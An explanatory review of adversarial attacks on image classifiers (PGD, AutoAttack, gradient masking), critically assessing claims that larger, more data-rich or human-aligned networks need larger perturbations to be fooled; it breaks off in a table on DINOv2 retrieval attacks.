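# Do larger models, more data and brain-like training make deep networks less sensitive to adversarial attacks?

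## What is an adversarial attack, and how is a network's sensitivity to it measured?

A deep neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. An image classifier is a network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its answer. An adversarial attack slightly alters an input to make the network get it wrong, and people often cannot see the change. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

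Adversarial attacks are a security problem because someone may want to attack a deployed system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also gives a scientific reason to study them. On tasks where networks beat people, an attacker can often push the networks' accuracy down to random guessing, which suggests that networks and people reach their decisions differently. People do seem to fall for some adversarial examples when they have very little time to look. The weakness may fade as networks gain parameters and training data, as many of their other weaknesses have, or when training pushes them to process images more as brains do. Testing either possibility requires a measure of sensitivity, which researchers have repeatedly got wrong.

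Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. For an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, they looked for the shortest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$, while every one of the $m$ pixel values stays in its legal range:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \;\; x+r \in [0,1]^m .$$

Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it with an optimiser that balances the size of the change against the network's loss (the number that training tries to lower, which is large when the network is wrong). They found a nearby adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made one of these networks, the well-known photograph classifier AlexNet, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

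### The rules of the attack

A measurement of a network's sensitivity means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success.

For images, the limit on changes is usually a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the size of the change under a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that fixes these budgets so that results are comparable. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, is 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2. A budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For ImageNet, a much larger collection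 of photographs, the budget is 4/255 under ℓ∞.

The two norms allow quite different attacks. An ℓ∞ attack can shift all 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3) of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 attack can change a single pixel value by 0.5, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. A black-box attacker has neither and works from the network's outputs, or from adversarial examples made for some other network. An attack can aim for any wrong answer (untargeted) or one particular wrong answer (targeted). Untargeted attacks are easier, so claims of robustness should be tested against them.

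Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists a network with only ordinary training, on unattacked data, that has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy under either norm. Robust accuracy also depends heavily on the budget. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that one defended network had a robust accuracy of 9.92% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 47.97% at 4/255. Another measure, used by Szegedy and colleagues, is the smallest change that fools the network on each image. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose smallest fooling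 change is larger than ε.

Ideally, we would measure a network's accuracy against every permitted change to each image, but nobody can compute this for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case) even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives an upper bound on this accuracy, because the network fails on every image for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and a better attack might find more. Certification methods prove a lower bound, though often a very loose one. Occasionally the two bounds are close. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the proven lower bound is 93.32% and the accuracy under the attacks that Croce and Hein ran is 93.96%, so the true figure lies between them. Most networks in the literature have only an upper bound, and how close it is to the true accuracy depends on how thorough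 the attacks were.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear model. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of the $n$ inputs, $w^\top x$. An attacker adds a change $\delta$ with no entry larger than ε. The score then moves by

$$w^\top \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| ,$$

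and the attacker reaches this maximum by raising each input whose weight is positive by ε and lowering each input whose weight is negative by the same amount. If the weights average $m$ in size, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$. No single input has moved by more than ε, yet the total grows with the number of inputs.

Take weights that average 0.01 in size. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the score can move by about 0.96. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 × 224 has 150,528 inputs, and there the score can move by about 24, although ε is only half as large. (This holds the weights at the same size. If they shrink as inputs are added, the shift grows more slowly or not at all.)

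Random noise has a much smaller effect. If each input moves up or down by ε with equal probability, and every weight has size exactly 0.01, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then $\varepsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017 for the small image and 0.06 for the large one. The deliberate change has an effect $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, which is 55 times for the small image and 388 times for the large one. A network can therefore tolerate considerable random noise and still fail under a much smaller deliberate change.

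Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they are close enough to linear near a given image for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss $L$ once and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct class. The method fooled a wide variety of models, and for a while its success counted as the main evidence for the linear account. That inference now looks too quick. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced what networks compute along a straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart, and found more non-linearity in that direction than in random ones. The sum over many inputs still explains how tiny changes can matter in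 principle. As a description of what goes on inside a deep network it is incomplete.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

If the loss bends along the way, one large step is a poor way to climb it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the ℓ∞ version as

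$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves a point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. The attack usually starts from a random point in the region, and an evaluator can run it several times from different starts.

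Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better than PGD, and that a network that resists PGD should resist those attacks too.

Their defence follows from this. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training picks the weights that minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

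$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is the training, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels. In practice, each training step uses PGD to attack the current network on a new batch of images, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly. With ten attack steps, one training step takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a common variant that keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on that image and on its attacked copy. An adjustable coefficient on the penalty controls the trade-off between clean accuracy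 and robust accuracy.

The approach of Mądry and colleagues has held up against stronger attacks. Croce and Hein re-tested the group's CIFAR-10 network and measured 44.04% robust accuracy, three points below the reported 47.04%, while many later defences lost far more.

### Gradient masking

PGD uses a network's gradients to search for adversarial examples. If the gradients are misleading, the search can fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby, which makes robust accuracy look high. Researchers call this gradient masking.

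Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these used operations with no usable derivative, such as rounding the input. Others added randomness, so the gradient of any single run was a poor guide to average behaviour. Others ran a network repeatedly inside the defence, until the gradient vanished or exploded. An attacker can get around the first kind by running the defended network as it is and substituting a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient, the second by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and the third by rewriting the problem in variables that avoid the long computation. Athalye and colleagues used these methods to break six of the seven defences completely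 and the seventh partially.

They also listed ways to spot a flawed attack. A one-step attack should never beat an iterative one, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient methods miss. A larger budget should make the attack more successful, and an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to zero. If the results violate any of these expectations, the attack is probably flawed and the reported robustness is suspect.

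Masking can arise unintentionally, simply from the scale of a network's class scores. PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant leaves the network's answers unchanged but pushes that probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein show this on a network with 81.30% clean accuracy. An attack on the cross-entropy loss left 79.67% of the images correctly classified, while an attack using a different loss left only 41.16%. The network's creators had reported 43.17%, so masking had not misled them. Even TRADES can mask gradients at some settings of batch size and learning rate, according to the summary of work by Li and colleagues in *Auto-ART* (2026).

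### AutoAttack, and what it cannot settle

The loss that worked there is the difference of logits ratio. It takes the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, divides it by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores, and puts a minus sign in front. While the network still answers correctly, the correct class has the largest score, $s_1$. With $s_2$ and $s_3$ for the next two scores, the loss is then

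$$-\,\frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_3} ,$$

which rises to 0 as the runner-up draws level.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the top and the bottom equally, so the trick with scale has no effect. Croce and Hein built this loss into AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that a tester runs without tuning:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
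- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, again with nine target classes;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Combining attacks matters because individual attacks sometimes fail badly. In the worst case among the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, the cross-entropy attack was 89 percentage points weaker than the best attack on the same model. For 48 of the 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

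*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. However, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that inconsistencies between robustness tests can still severely distort the results, and offers a benchmark that ranks implementations of attacks.

Even when well tuned, a fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because the defence may happen to block just those attacks. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they examined. Nearly all of the thirteen papers had already reported their own adaptive attacks. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one.

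Tramèr and colleagues tailored each attack to the defence instead of running a standard set of tests. They read the defence's paper and code, guessed which component was stopping the attack, wrote a loss that rose only as the network got closer to a mistake, chose an optimiser for it, and tried again. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and most of the defences added nothing over an undefended baseline. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, so they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They say that a claim for the underlying ideas needs a strong adaptive test behind it, not that the ideas are worthless. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a defence works, although one successful attack is enough to refute it.

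RobustBench is a compromise between an easy, repeatable test and one that a skilled attacker tailors by hand. It runs AutoAttack on every entry and excludes three kinds of defence for which AutoAttack is unreliable: networks whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues judge that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Excluded networks may still be robust, and randomness in particular can help, but they need to be evaluated by hand.

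AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even when a defence follows the rules. One defence had a robust accuracy of 52.4% according to its creators, but only 18.5% under AutoAttack, and 7.4% when the RobustBench team ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. The team had noticed that a black-box attack outdid the white-box ones, which is one of the symptoms listed above. The software now prints a warning when this happens.

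### Three things that papers call robustness

Papers use the one word for three different measurements, and a network can do well on one and terribly on another.

The mildest test measures accuracy under fixed corruptions. The tester applies noise, blur or similar damage to the images at several levels of severity and averages the network's accuracy. The damage isn't chosen to make the network fail, so this test is useful for estimating how the network will handle bad weather or a cheap camera.

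Another measure is accuracy under attacks that were not optimised against the model being tested. The tester may use adversarial examples made for a different network, or run an off-the-shelf attack that the defence happens to block. Examples made for one network often fool another, an effect known as transfer, and they may be the only option for an attacker with no access to the target. But this accuracy depends on both how robust the network is and how well the attack suits it, and the two cannot be separated using the score alone.

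The most demanding measure is worst-case accuracy under adaptive attack, where the attacker knows both the network and its defence and has designed the attack around them. Only this measure shows whether the network is secure, meaning whether someone who wants it to fail can make it fail.

An experiment from the first paper on the subject shows how far apart these can lie. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors at all. Adversarial examples made for a somewhat larger network, with an average distortion of 0.065, caused 20.3% errors. Examples made for the network itself caused 100% errors, with an average distortion of 0.058. The faintest change did the most damage. (The 100% is partly by construction, since the search enlarged each change until it succeeded;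 the telling part is how little enlargement it needed.)

Training against one kind of disturbance may also fail to protect against another. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images in which every pixel was randomly raised or lowered by ε. FGSM examples at the same ε still caused an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% without this training. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but the test used the same one-step attack as the training, so we can infer little about how the network would perform against PGD, let alone an adaptive attacker.

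The worst-case figure holds for only one norm and one budget, while a real attacker can also rotate the picture, recolour it or put a sticker on the object. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on their leaderboard does not make a deployed system safe.

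## Do more accurate and more human-aligned networks need larger changes to be fooled?

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 image classifiers and concluded that larger networks, larger training sets and training that aligns networks with biological vision can all make networks less sensitive to adversarial attacks. In their data, more accurate networks tended to need larger changes before they failed, and training networks to look where people look also seemed to help. But the researchers used a weak attack, did not adapt it to the human-aligned networks, and did not vary size or data separately, so their results support a narrower claim than their conclusion.

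### The smallest change that works

Most of the networks came pretrained from a public software library. Of these, 127 were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, 123 were vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other, and 15 combined the two designs. The researchers appear to have trained the remaining 18 themselves, four with adversarial training and 14 with the neural harmonizer, a method for making networks more human-like.

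They tested each network on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each from a different category, and looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make the network answer wrongly. PGD works within a fixed budget, so they combined it with a binary search over budgets between 0.001 and 10. In each round, they ran three steps of PGD with a budget halfway between the current limits. If the attack succeeded, that budget became the new upper limit, and if it failed, the new lower limit. They repeated this until the two limits nearly met, then measured the ℓ2 distance between the original picture and the attacked one. A network's perturbation tolerance is the average of these distances over all the pictures.

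The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists several attacks designed to find the smallest changes that fool a network, such as Fast Minimum-Norm. Linsley and colleagues chose a short PGD attack partly for speed, but attacking one network still took between 30 minutes and four hours.

Tolerance rose with accuracy. The Spearman correlation between the two, which compares the networks' rankings on each measure and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.70. Vision transformers were more tolerant than convolutional networks on average. The most accurate network, a giant transformer called EVA with 89.57% accuracy on ImageNet, was about as tolerant as the adversarially trained networks, although nobody had trained it to resist attacks. The researchers report that the pattern also held under ℓ∞ attacks, with a correlation of 0.72. (Their appendix gives the same figure for something else,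 the correlation between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tolerance, so it is unclear which of the two it describes.)

### Where the changes fall

A large change may still escape notice if it falls on a part of the picture that people ignore. Linsley and colleagues therefore argue that a successful attack on a robust network should also have to alter the features that people use to recognise the object. To test this, they needed a record of those features.

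They took it from ClickMe, an online game. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) describes the game in detail. A player sees a picture and selects the parts that seem most useful for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network tries to name the object as quickly as possible. Another person does the naming in Clicktionary, a smaller and more reliable version of the game. The importance of a pixel is the probability that players selected it. ClickMe has produced importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures, and the maps tend to highlight the faces of animals and the wheels and fronts of cars.

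For each picture, Linsley and colleagues computed the pixel-by-pixel Spearman correlation between the successful attack and the human importance map. They call the average over all pictures adversarial alignment. It fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.53. EVA scored −0.15, so attacks on it fell mostly on regions that people consider unimportant. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, scored 0.38. Among networks with ordinary training, those that needed larger changes to be fooled therefore tended to be attacked in regions that people consider less important.

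An attack could get a respectable score for adversarial alignment merely by concentrating on the centre of every picture, rather than on features such as the monkey's face. Objects in ImageNet are often near the middle of the picture, and so are the players' clicks. When Fel and colleagues compared human maps with maps of what networks rely on, they also tested how well the average of all the ClickMe maps predicted the individual ones. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this average.

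### How the neural harmonizer works

Fel and colleagues developed the harmonizer because networks' visual strategies were becoming less like people's as accuracy improved. They scored each network by the correlation between its importance maps and the human ones, divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. The highest score was 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network they compared (85.8%), scored only 22%.

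A network's saliency map, the gradient of its output with respect to each pixel, shows which pixels the network relies on. A pixel has high saliency if changing it slightly would change the output a lot. The harmonizer adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between this map and the human one.

Comparing the two maps directly, pixel by pixel, would punish a network for being slightly off. The harmonizer instead blurs and shrinks both maps several times and compares them at every scale. At each scale, it rescales both maps to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because raw gradients and click probabilities have quite different sizes. It then sets all negative values to zero, so that only the regions of above-average importance count. The full loss for a picture $x$ with correct class $y$ and human map $\phi$ is

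$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\| \big(z(\mathcal{P}_i(g(f_\theta,x)))\big)^+ - \big(z(\mathcal{P}_i(\phi))\big)^+ \Big\|_2 \;+\; L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta,x,y) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2 .$$

Here $g$ is the saliency map of the network $f_\theta$, $\mathcal{P}_i$ produces the $i$-th of the $N$ scales, $z$ does the rescaling, and the plus sign removes negative values. $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, and the last term discourages large weights. The coefficient $\lambda_1$ sets how much the human maps matter. For training pictures without a human map, the first term is left out.

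Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. The human alignment of a vision transformer rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Two other networks also improved on both measures, while the accuracy of the fourth barely changed.

They also tested whether harmonized networks use the highlighted features as people do, since a network could have human-looking gradients but base its decisions on other features. They gave 199 people about half a second to judge whether a picture contained an animal, with only some of its important pixels visible, and gave networks the same task. As more pixels appeared, the accuracy of the harmonized networks, especially the transformer, rose in a pattern closer to people's. The training loss doesn't include these decisions, so this is good evidence that the method affects more than the saliency map.

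### What harmonizing did to the attacks

Linsley and colleagues harmonized 14 networks, most of them variants of two designs with different coefficients. The networks' accuracy ranged from 69.3% to 78.6%. For one of the designs, MaxViT Tiny, putting ten times as much weight on the human maps raised human alignment from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78.6% to 78.1%.

Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps significantly better than attacks on any other network did. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture alone. The researchers also report that harmonizing increased tolerance. A harmonized ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, had a tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, and was 14% more accurate. They describe the harmonized network as approaching the adversarially trained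 one, though its tolerance was only about 61% as high. They plot the shift that harmonizing produced, but the text does not give the tolerance of a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe and no human maps, which we would need to judge how much harmonizing itself contributed.

### Is a larger smallest change the same as robustness?

Two networks can have the same tolerance but different robust accuracy, because tolerance is an average over pictures and robust accuracy is the share of pictures a network still classifies correctly at a given budget. Suppose fooling network A takes a change of 1 on every picture, while fooling network B takes 0.1 on half of them and 1.9 on the rest. Both have a tolerance of 1, but at a budget of 0.5, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. Tolerance can also rise without improving robust accuracy. If the smallest change that fools a network doubles from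 0.1 to 0.2 on every picture, its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is still zero.

The published distances are hard to compare with standard budgets because their units are unclear. Linsley and colleagues kept the pixel values between 0 and 255. If they also measured distance on that scale, a distance of 23.95, spread evenly over a picture of the usual size, would change each value by only 0.06 of a brightness step. That change would be invisible, yet they describe some of the attacks on their largest networks as visible. If they measured distance on a scale from 0 to 1 instead, the same distance would change each value by almost 16 brightness steps, about four times the usual ImageNet budget under ℓ∞. Both of the ResNet-50 distances also exceed 10, the stated upper limit of the search. Perhaps they set the limit and measured the distance at different stages of image processing. Without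 knowing the units, we can't tell from their data what robust accuracy any of these networks would have at a standard budget.

How pictures that a network already gets wrong are treated matters more for the correlation of 0.70. On such a picture, even a tiny attack counts as a success, so the search ends near its lower limit. Linsley and colleagues do not mention leaving these pictures out, and their published procedure has no step for it. If they kept them, and every network needed a change of 1 on the pictures it classified correctly and almost 0 on the others, a network with 70% accuracy would have a tolerance of about 0.7, and one with 90% accuracy about 0.9. Tolerance would track accuracy perfectly even though no network was harder to attack than any other. This effect is too small to explain large differences in tolerance, but a rank correlation responds to small differences too.

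Image size may have contributed to the trend. Each network received images prepared by its own procedure, and EVA, as its full name indicates, takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, while many networks take 224 × 224. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance is 1.5 times as large for the bigger image. The researchers report no correction for this, so some of EVA's tolerance could come from its larger images.

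Finally, three steps of PGD from a single start will often miss smaller changes that would also have fooled the network. Linsley and colleagues defend their choice by citing Mądry and colleagues on the strength of PGD, but Mądry and colleagues based their argument on attacks run from many starting points until the loss levelled off. If three steps are nearly enough for an older convolutional network but far too few for a recent transformer, the transformer will look more tolerant than it is.

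They repeated part of the work with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is slower and usually finds smaller changes. On 100 pictures and 100 networks, the results of the two attacks had a correlation of 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for adversarial alignment. The ranking of networks is therefore not just a result of using a short PGD attack. However, the correlations don't show whether the Carlini–Wagner attack found much smaller changes, because two attacks can rank networks similarly even if one finds changes a tenth as large.

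### Size, data and accuracy rose together

Linsley and colleagues compared tolerance with ImageNet accuracy, not with the number of parameters or training pictures, so their study is only indirect evidence about scale. More accurate networks tend to be larger and trained on more data, but they are also newer, and designers have changed many other things over the years, including the architecture, picture size and training recipe. Transformers were more tolerant than convolutional networks on average, so their arrival may explain part of the trend.

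Many of the 283 networks are also similar in design, such as the 22 versions of a convolutional network called RegNet. They therefore aren't independent observations, and the evidence for a general trend is weaker than 283 unrelated networks would provide. Isolating the effects of size and data would require training a single design at several sizes on the same data, then at one size on different amounts of data.

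The researchers also did not test scale and human alignment together. They harmonized only networks trained on ImageNet, because the ClickMe maps cover only ImageNet pictures, and none of the harmonized networks exceeded 78.6% accuracy. They suspect, reasonably, that harmonizing larger networks would bring further gains, but nobody knows whether harmonizing a network like EVA would move attacks onto the objects without reducing its tolerance.

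### The attack and the training use the same gradients

Linsley and colleagues used the same short PGD attack on all the networks and did not design one for the harmonized networks. This is a serious gap for this method because the harmonizer changes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and PGD uses a closely related gradient to decide how to change the image.

It also makes the result about attack location less surprising. Training rewards the network for having large gradients on the monkey's face, and PGD follows the gradients, so it changes the face. With only three steps, the attack has little opportunity to move far from where the gradient first pointed. The networks clearly learned something from the harmonizer that carries over to new pictures, but the loss already optimizes for something close to a match between the attacks and the ClickMe maps.

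Because the harmonizer trains the gradient directly, some of the gain in tolerance could be gradient masking. There is no particular sign of this, but the published tests could easily have missed it. An evaluator could check by running PGD for hundreds of steps, trying the gradient-free Square Attack, or testing whether adversarial examples made on an unharmonized copy of the same network fool the harmonized one. The Carlini–Wagner check does not rule out masking, since it also relies on gradients and the researchers do not say whether the sample included any harmonized networks.

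### Is an attack on the face less harmful than one on the background?

The argument for adversarial alignment is that an attack on features people use will also affect people. They will notice the attack or find the object harder to recognise themselves, so the attack will no longer serve its purpose. This is surely right in the extreme case, where an attacker has to change a picture of a monkey until people no longer see a monkey, because the network is then not wrong to give a different answer.

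The argument depends on the change being large, though. Google DeepMind (2024) points out that an attack can work without changing any pixel by more than two of the 255 brightness steps. A change that small is about as hard to see on a face as on the wall behind it. Linsley and colleagues say that fooling a robust network should require changes that are both large and on the object, but they showed none of the attacked pictures to human participants, so they have no direct evidence that people notice the attacks on harmonized networks or that these attacks affect people more than other attacks do.

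An attack that affects people is also not obviously harmless. Google DeepMind reports that adversarial pictures can sway human perception too. Attacks on the object are less harmful if people notice the tampering, but an attack that misleads people as well as the machine may be more harmful. It is worse than one that misleads only the machine when a person is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes.

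Adversarial alignment describes the change that one particular search found, but an attacker can also choose where to make changes. Someone who wanted to leave the monkey's face alone could restrict the attack to the background and accept a somewhat larger change. The relevant measurement for security would be how large the change has to be under that restriction. If harmonized networks needed far larger background changes than ordinary ones, that would strongly support the method, and the experiment would be easy to run.

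### Later work

Feng, Linsley and colleagues again find in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a later workshop version of the study, that tolerance rises and adversarial alignment falls as networks become more accurate. They now conclude that scaling combined with human-aligned training can "at least partially" reduce vulnerability to adversarial attacks. They also report that harmonizing and adversarial training both make networks more tolerant and bring attacks closer to the features people use, but that only harmonized networks keep their accuracy.

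The result for adversarial training complicates the case for human-like training, because adversarial training uses no human data. A network can apparently learn to depend on features that people recognise just from being trained to withstand attacks. The harmonizer's distinctive advantage would then be that it loses little accuracy, provided that its gains hold under stronger attacks.

No independent group appears to have repeated the attacks on harmonized networks, although Linsley and colleagues have released their code. The closest outside evidence is about human-likeness more generally. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared networks across many measures of alignment and found that a network's average alignment predicted its robustness poorly.

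## Do larger models resist attacks better without adversarial training?

Without adversarial training, larger models cope better than smaller ones with image changes chosen in advance. But when an attacker computes the change from the model's own gradients, size has made almost no difference in the tests closest to a controlled comparison.

### Changes fixed in advance

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 pretrained vision models on ImageNet. The models have 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some learned from labelled images, others such as CLIP learned to match images with captions, and self-supervised models such as DINOv2 learned from images alone.

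The researchers changed the pictures in six ways:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- semi-transparent circles laid over the picture, like those in some CAPTCHAs;
- a second set of masks, built from polygons of various shapes and colours;
- a new background, either black or noisy, behind the cut-out object;
- ImageNet-C, a collection of 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage;
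- ImageNet-R, which replaces photographs with paintings, sketches and embroidery of the same kinds of object.

They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change, and averaged it over the six categories. (For ImageNet-R, which has no unaltered originals, they estimated it from accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes.) Plotted against the number of training images, the averages fit

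$$\text{success rate} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images}).$$

The formula gives about 36% for 1.2 million images and about 23% for 22 billion, so an 18,000-fold increase in data goes with a fall of about 13 points. A tenfold increase in parameters goes with a fall of 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 for a tenfold increase in data.

### Is it the size or the data?

Bigger models usually get more data. Among these 36, the correlation between the two is 0.59, so each slope takes credit for some of the other's effect. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both at once:

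$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

The effect of model size barely changes, but the effect of data almost disappears. Increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion images now lowers the attack success rate by only two points.

Closer comparisons in the same study suggest a larger benefit from data than the fit across all the models does. Two CLIP models of the same design, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images from the same source, had attack success rates of 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. Two versions of BEiTv2, one with a further round of training on a set about ten times as large, differed by 5.3 points. The overall fit probably understates the benefit because the largest datasets come from the open web, and models trained on web data did six to seven points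 worse than the rest at equal size. Within both the web and non-web groups, a tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate by about 4.4 points.

DINOv2-G had the best result, at 10.3%. It has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million curated images. The SigLIP models, the nearest competitors from another family, were trained on about 155 times as many. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that curation can matter more than volume. The comparison is only suggestive, because DINOv2 also uses a different training method, and the CLIP models classified images from text prompts without training on ImageNet, which may have lowered their scores.

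The DINOv2 family best isolates the effect of size because all four versions were trained on the same images. The circle masks fooled the smallest version on 60.2% of pictures and the largest on 13.4%.

These gains are real, but they are weak evidence of security. Zimmerli and colleagues call the changes black-box attacks, but they used the same masks and filters on every model, without optimising them against any. Even a crude attacker could do much better than the average. Attacks on EVA02-L-14, one of the stronger CLIP models, have an average success rate of 18.5%, but an attacker who picked the most damaging circle mask would fool it on 69.8% of pictures. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and call for tests with gradient-based attacks to see whether the trends hold.

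### Attacks computed for each model

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) have now run such a test on DINOv2. In *Dithering Defense*, they attacked three of its four versions with full access to their weights. The task was image retrieval, in which a model ranks photographs of Oxford buildings by their similarity to a given photograph. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 when all the right photographs come first. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 3/255 and took 50 steps, each pushing the model's internal representation of the picture further from that of the original. They used ordinary PGD and SIA, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the picture so that the change survives later processing.

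The table sets their scores beside the success rate of the circle masks.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Fooled by circle masks | Retrieval, clean | Retrieval, PGD | Retrieval, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 21 | 60.2% | 84.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| DINOv2-B | 86 | 41.9% | 88.17 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| DINOv2-L | 300 | 21.2% | 88.91 | 0.46 | 1.56 |

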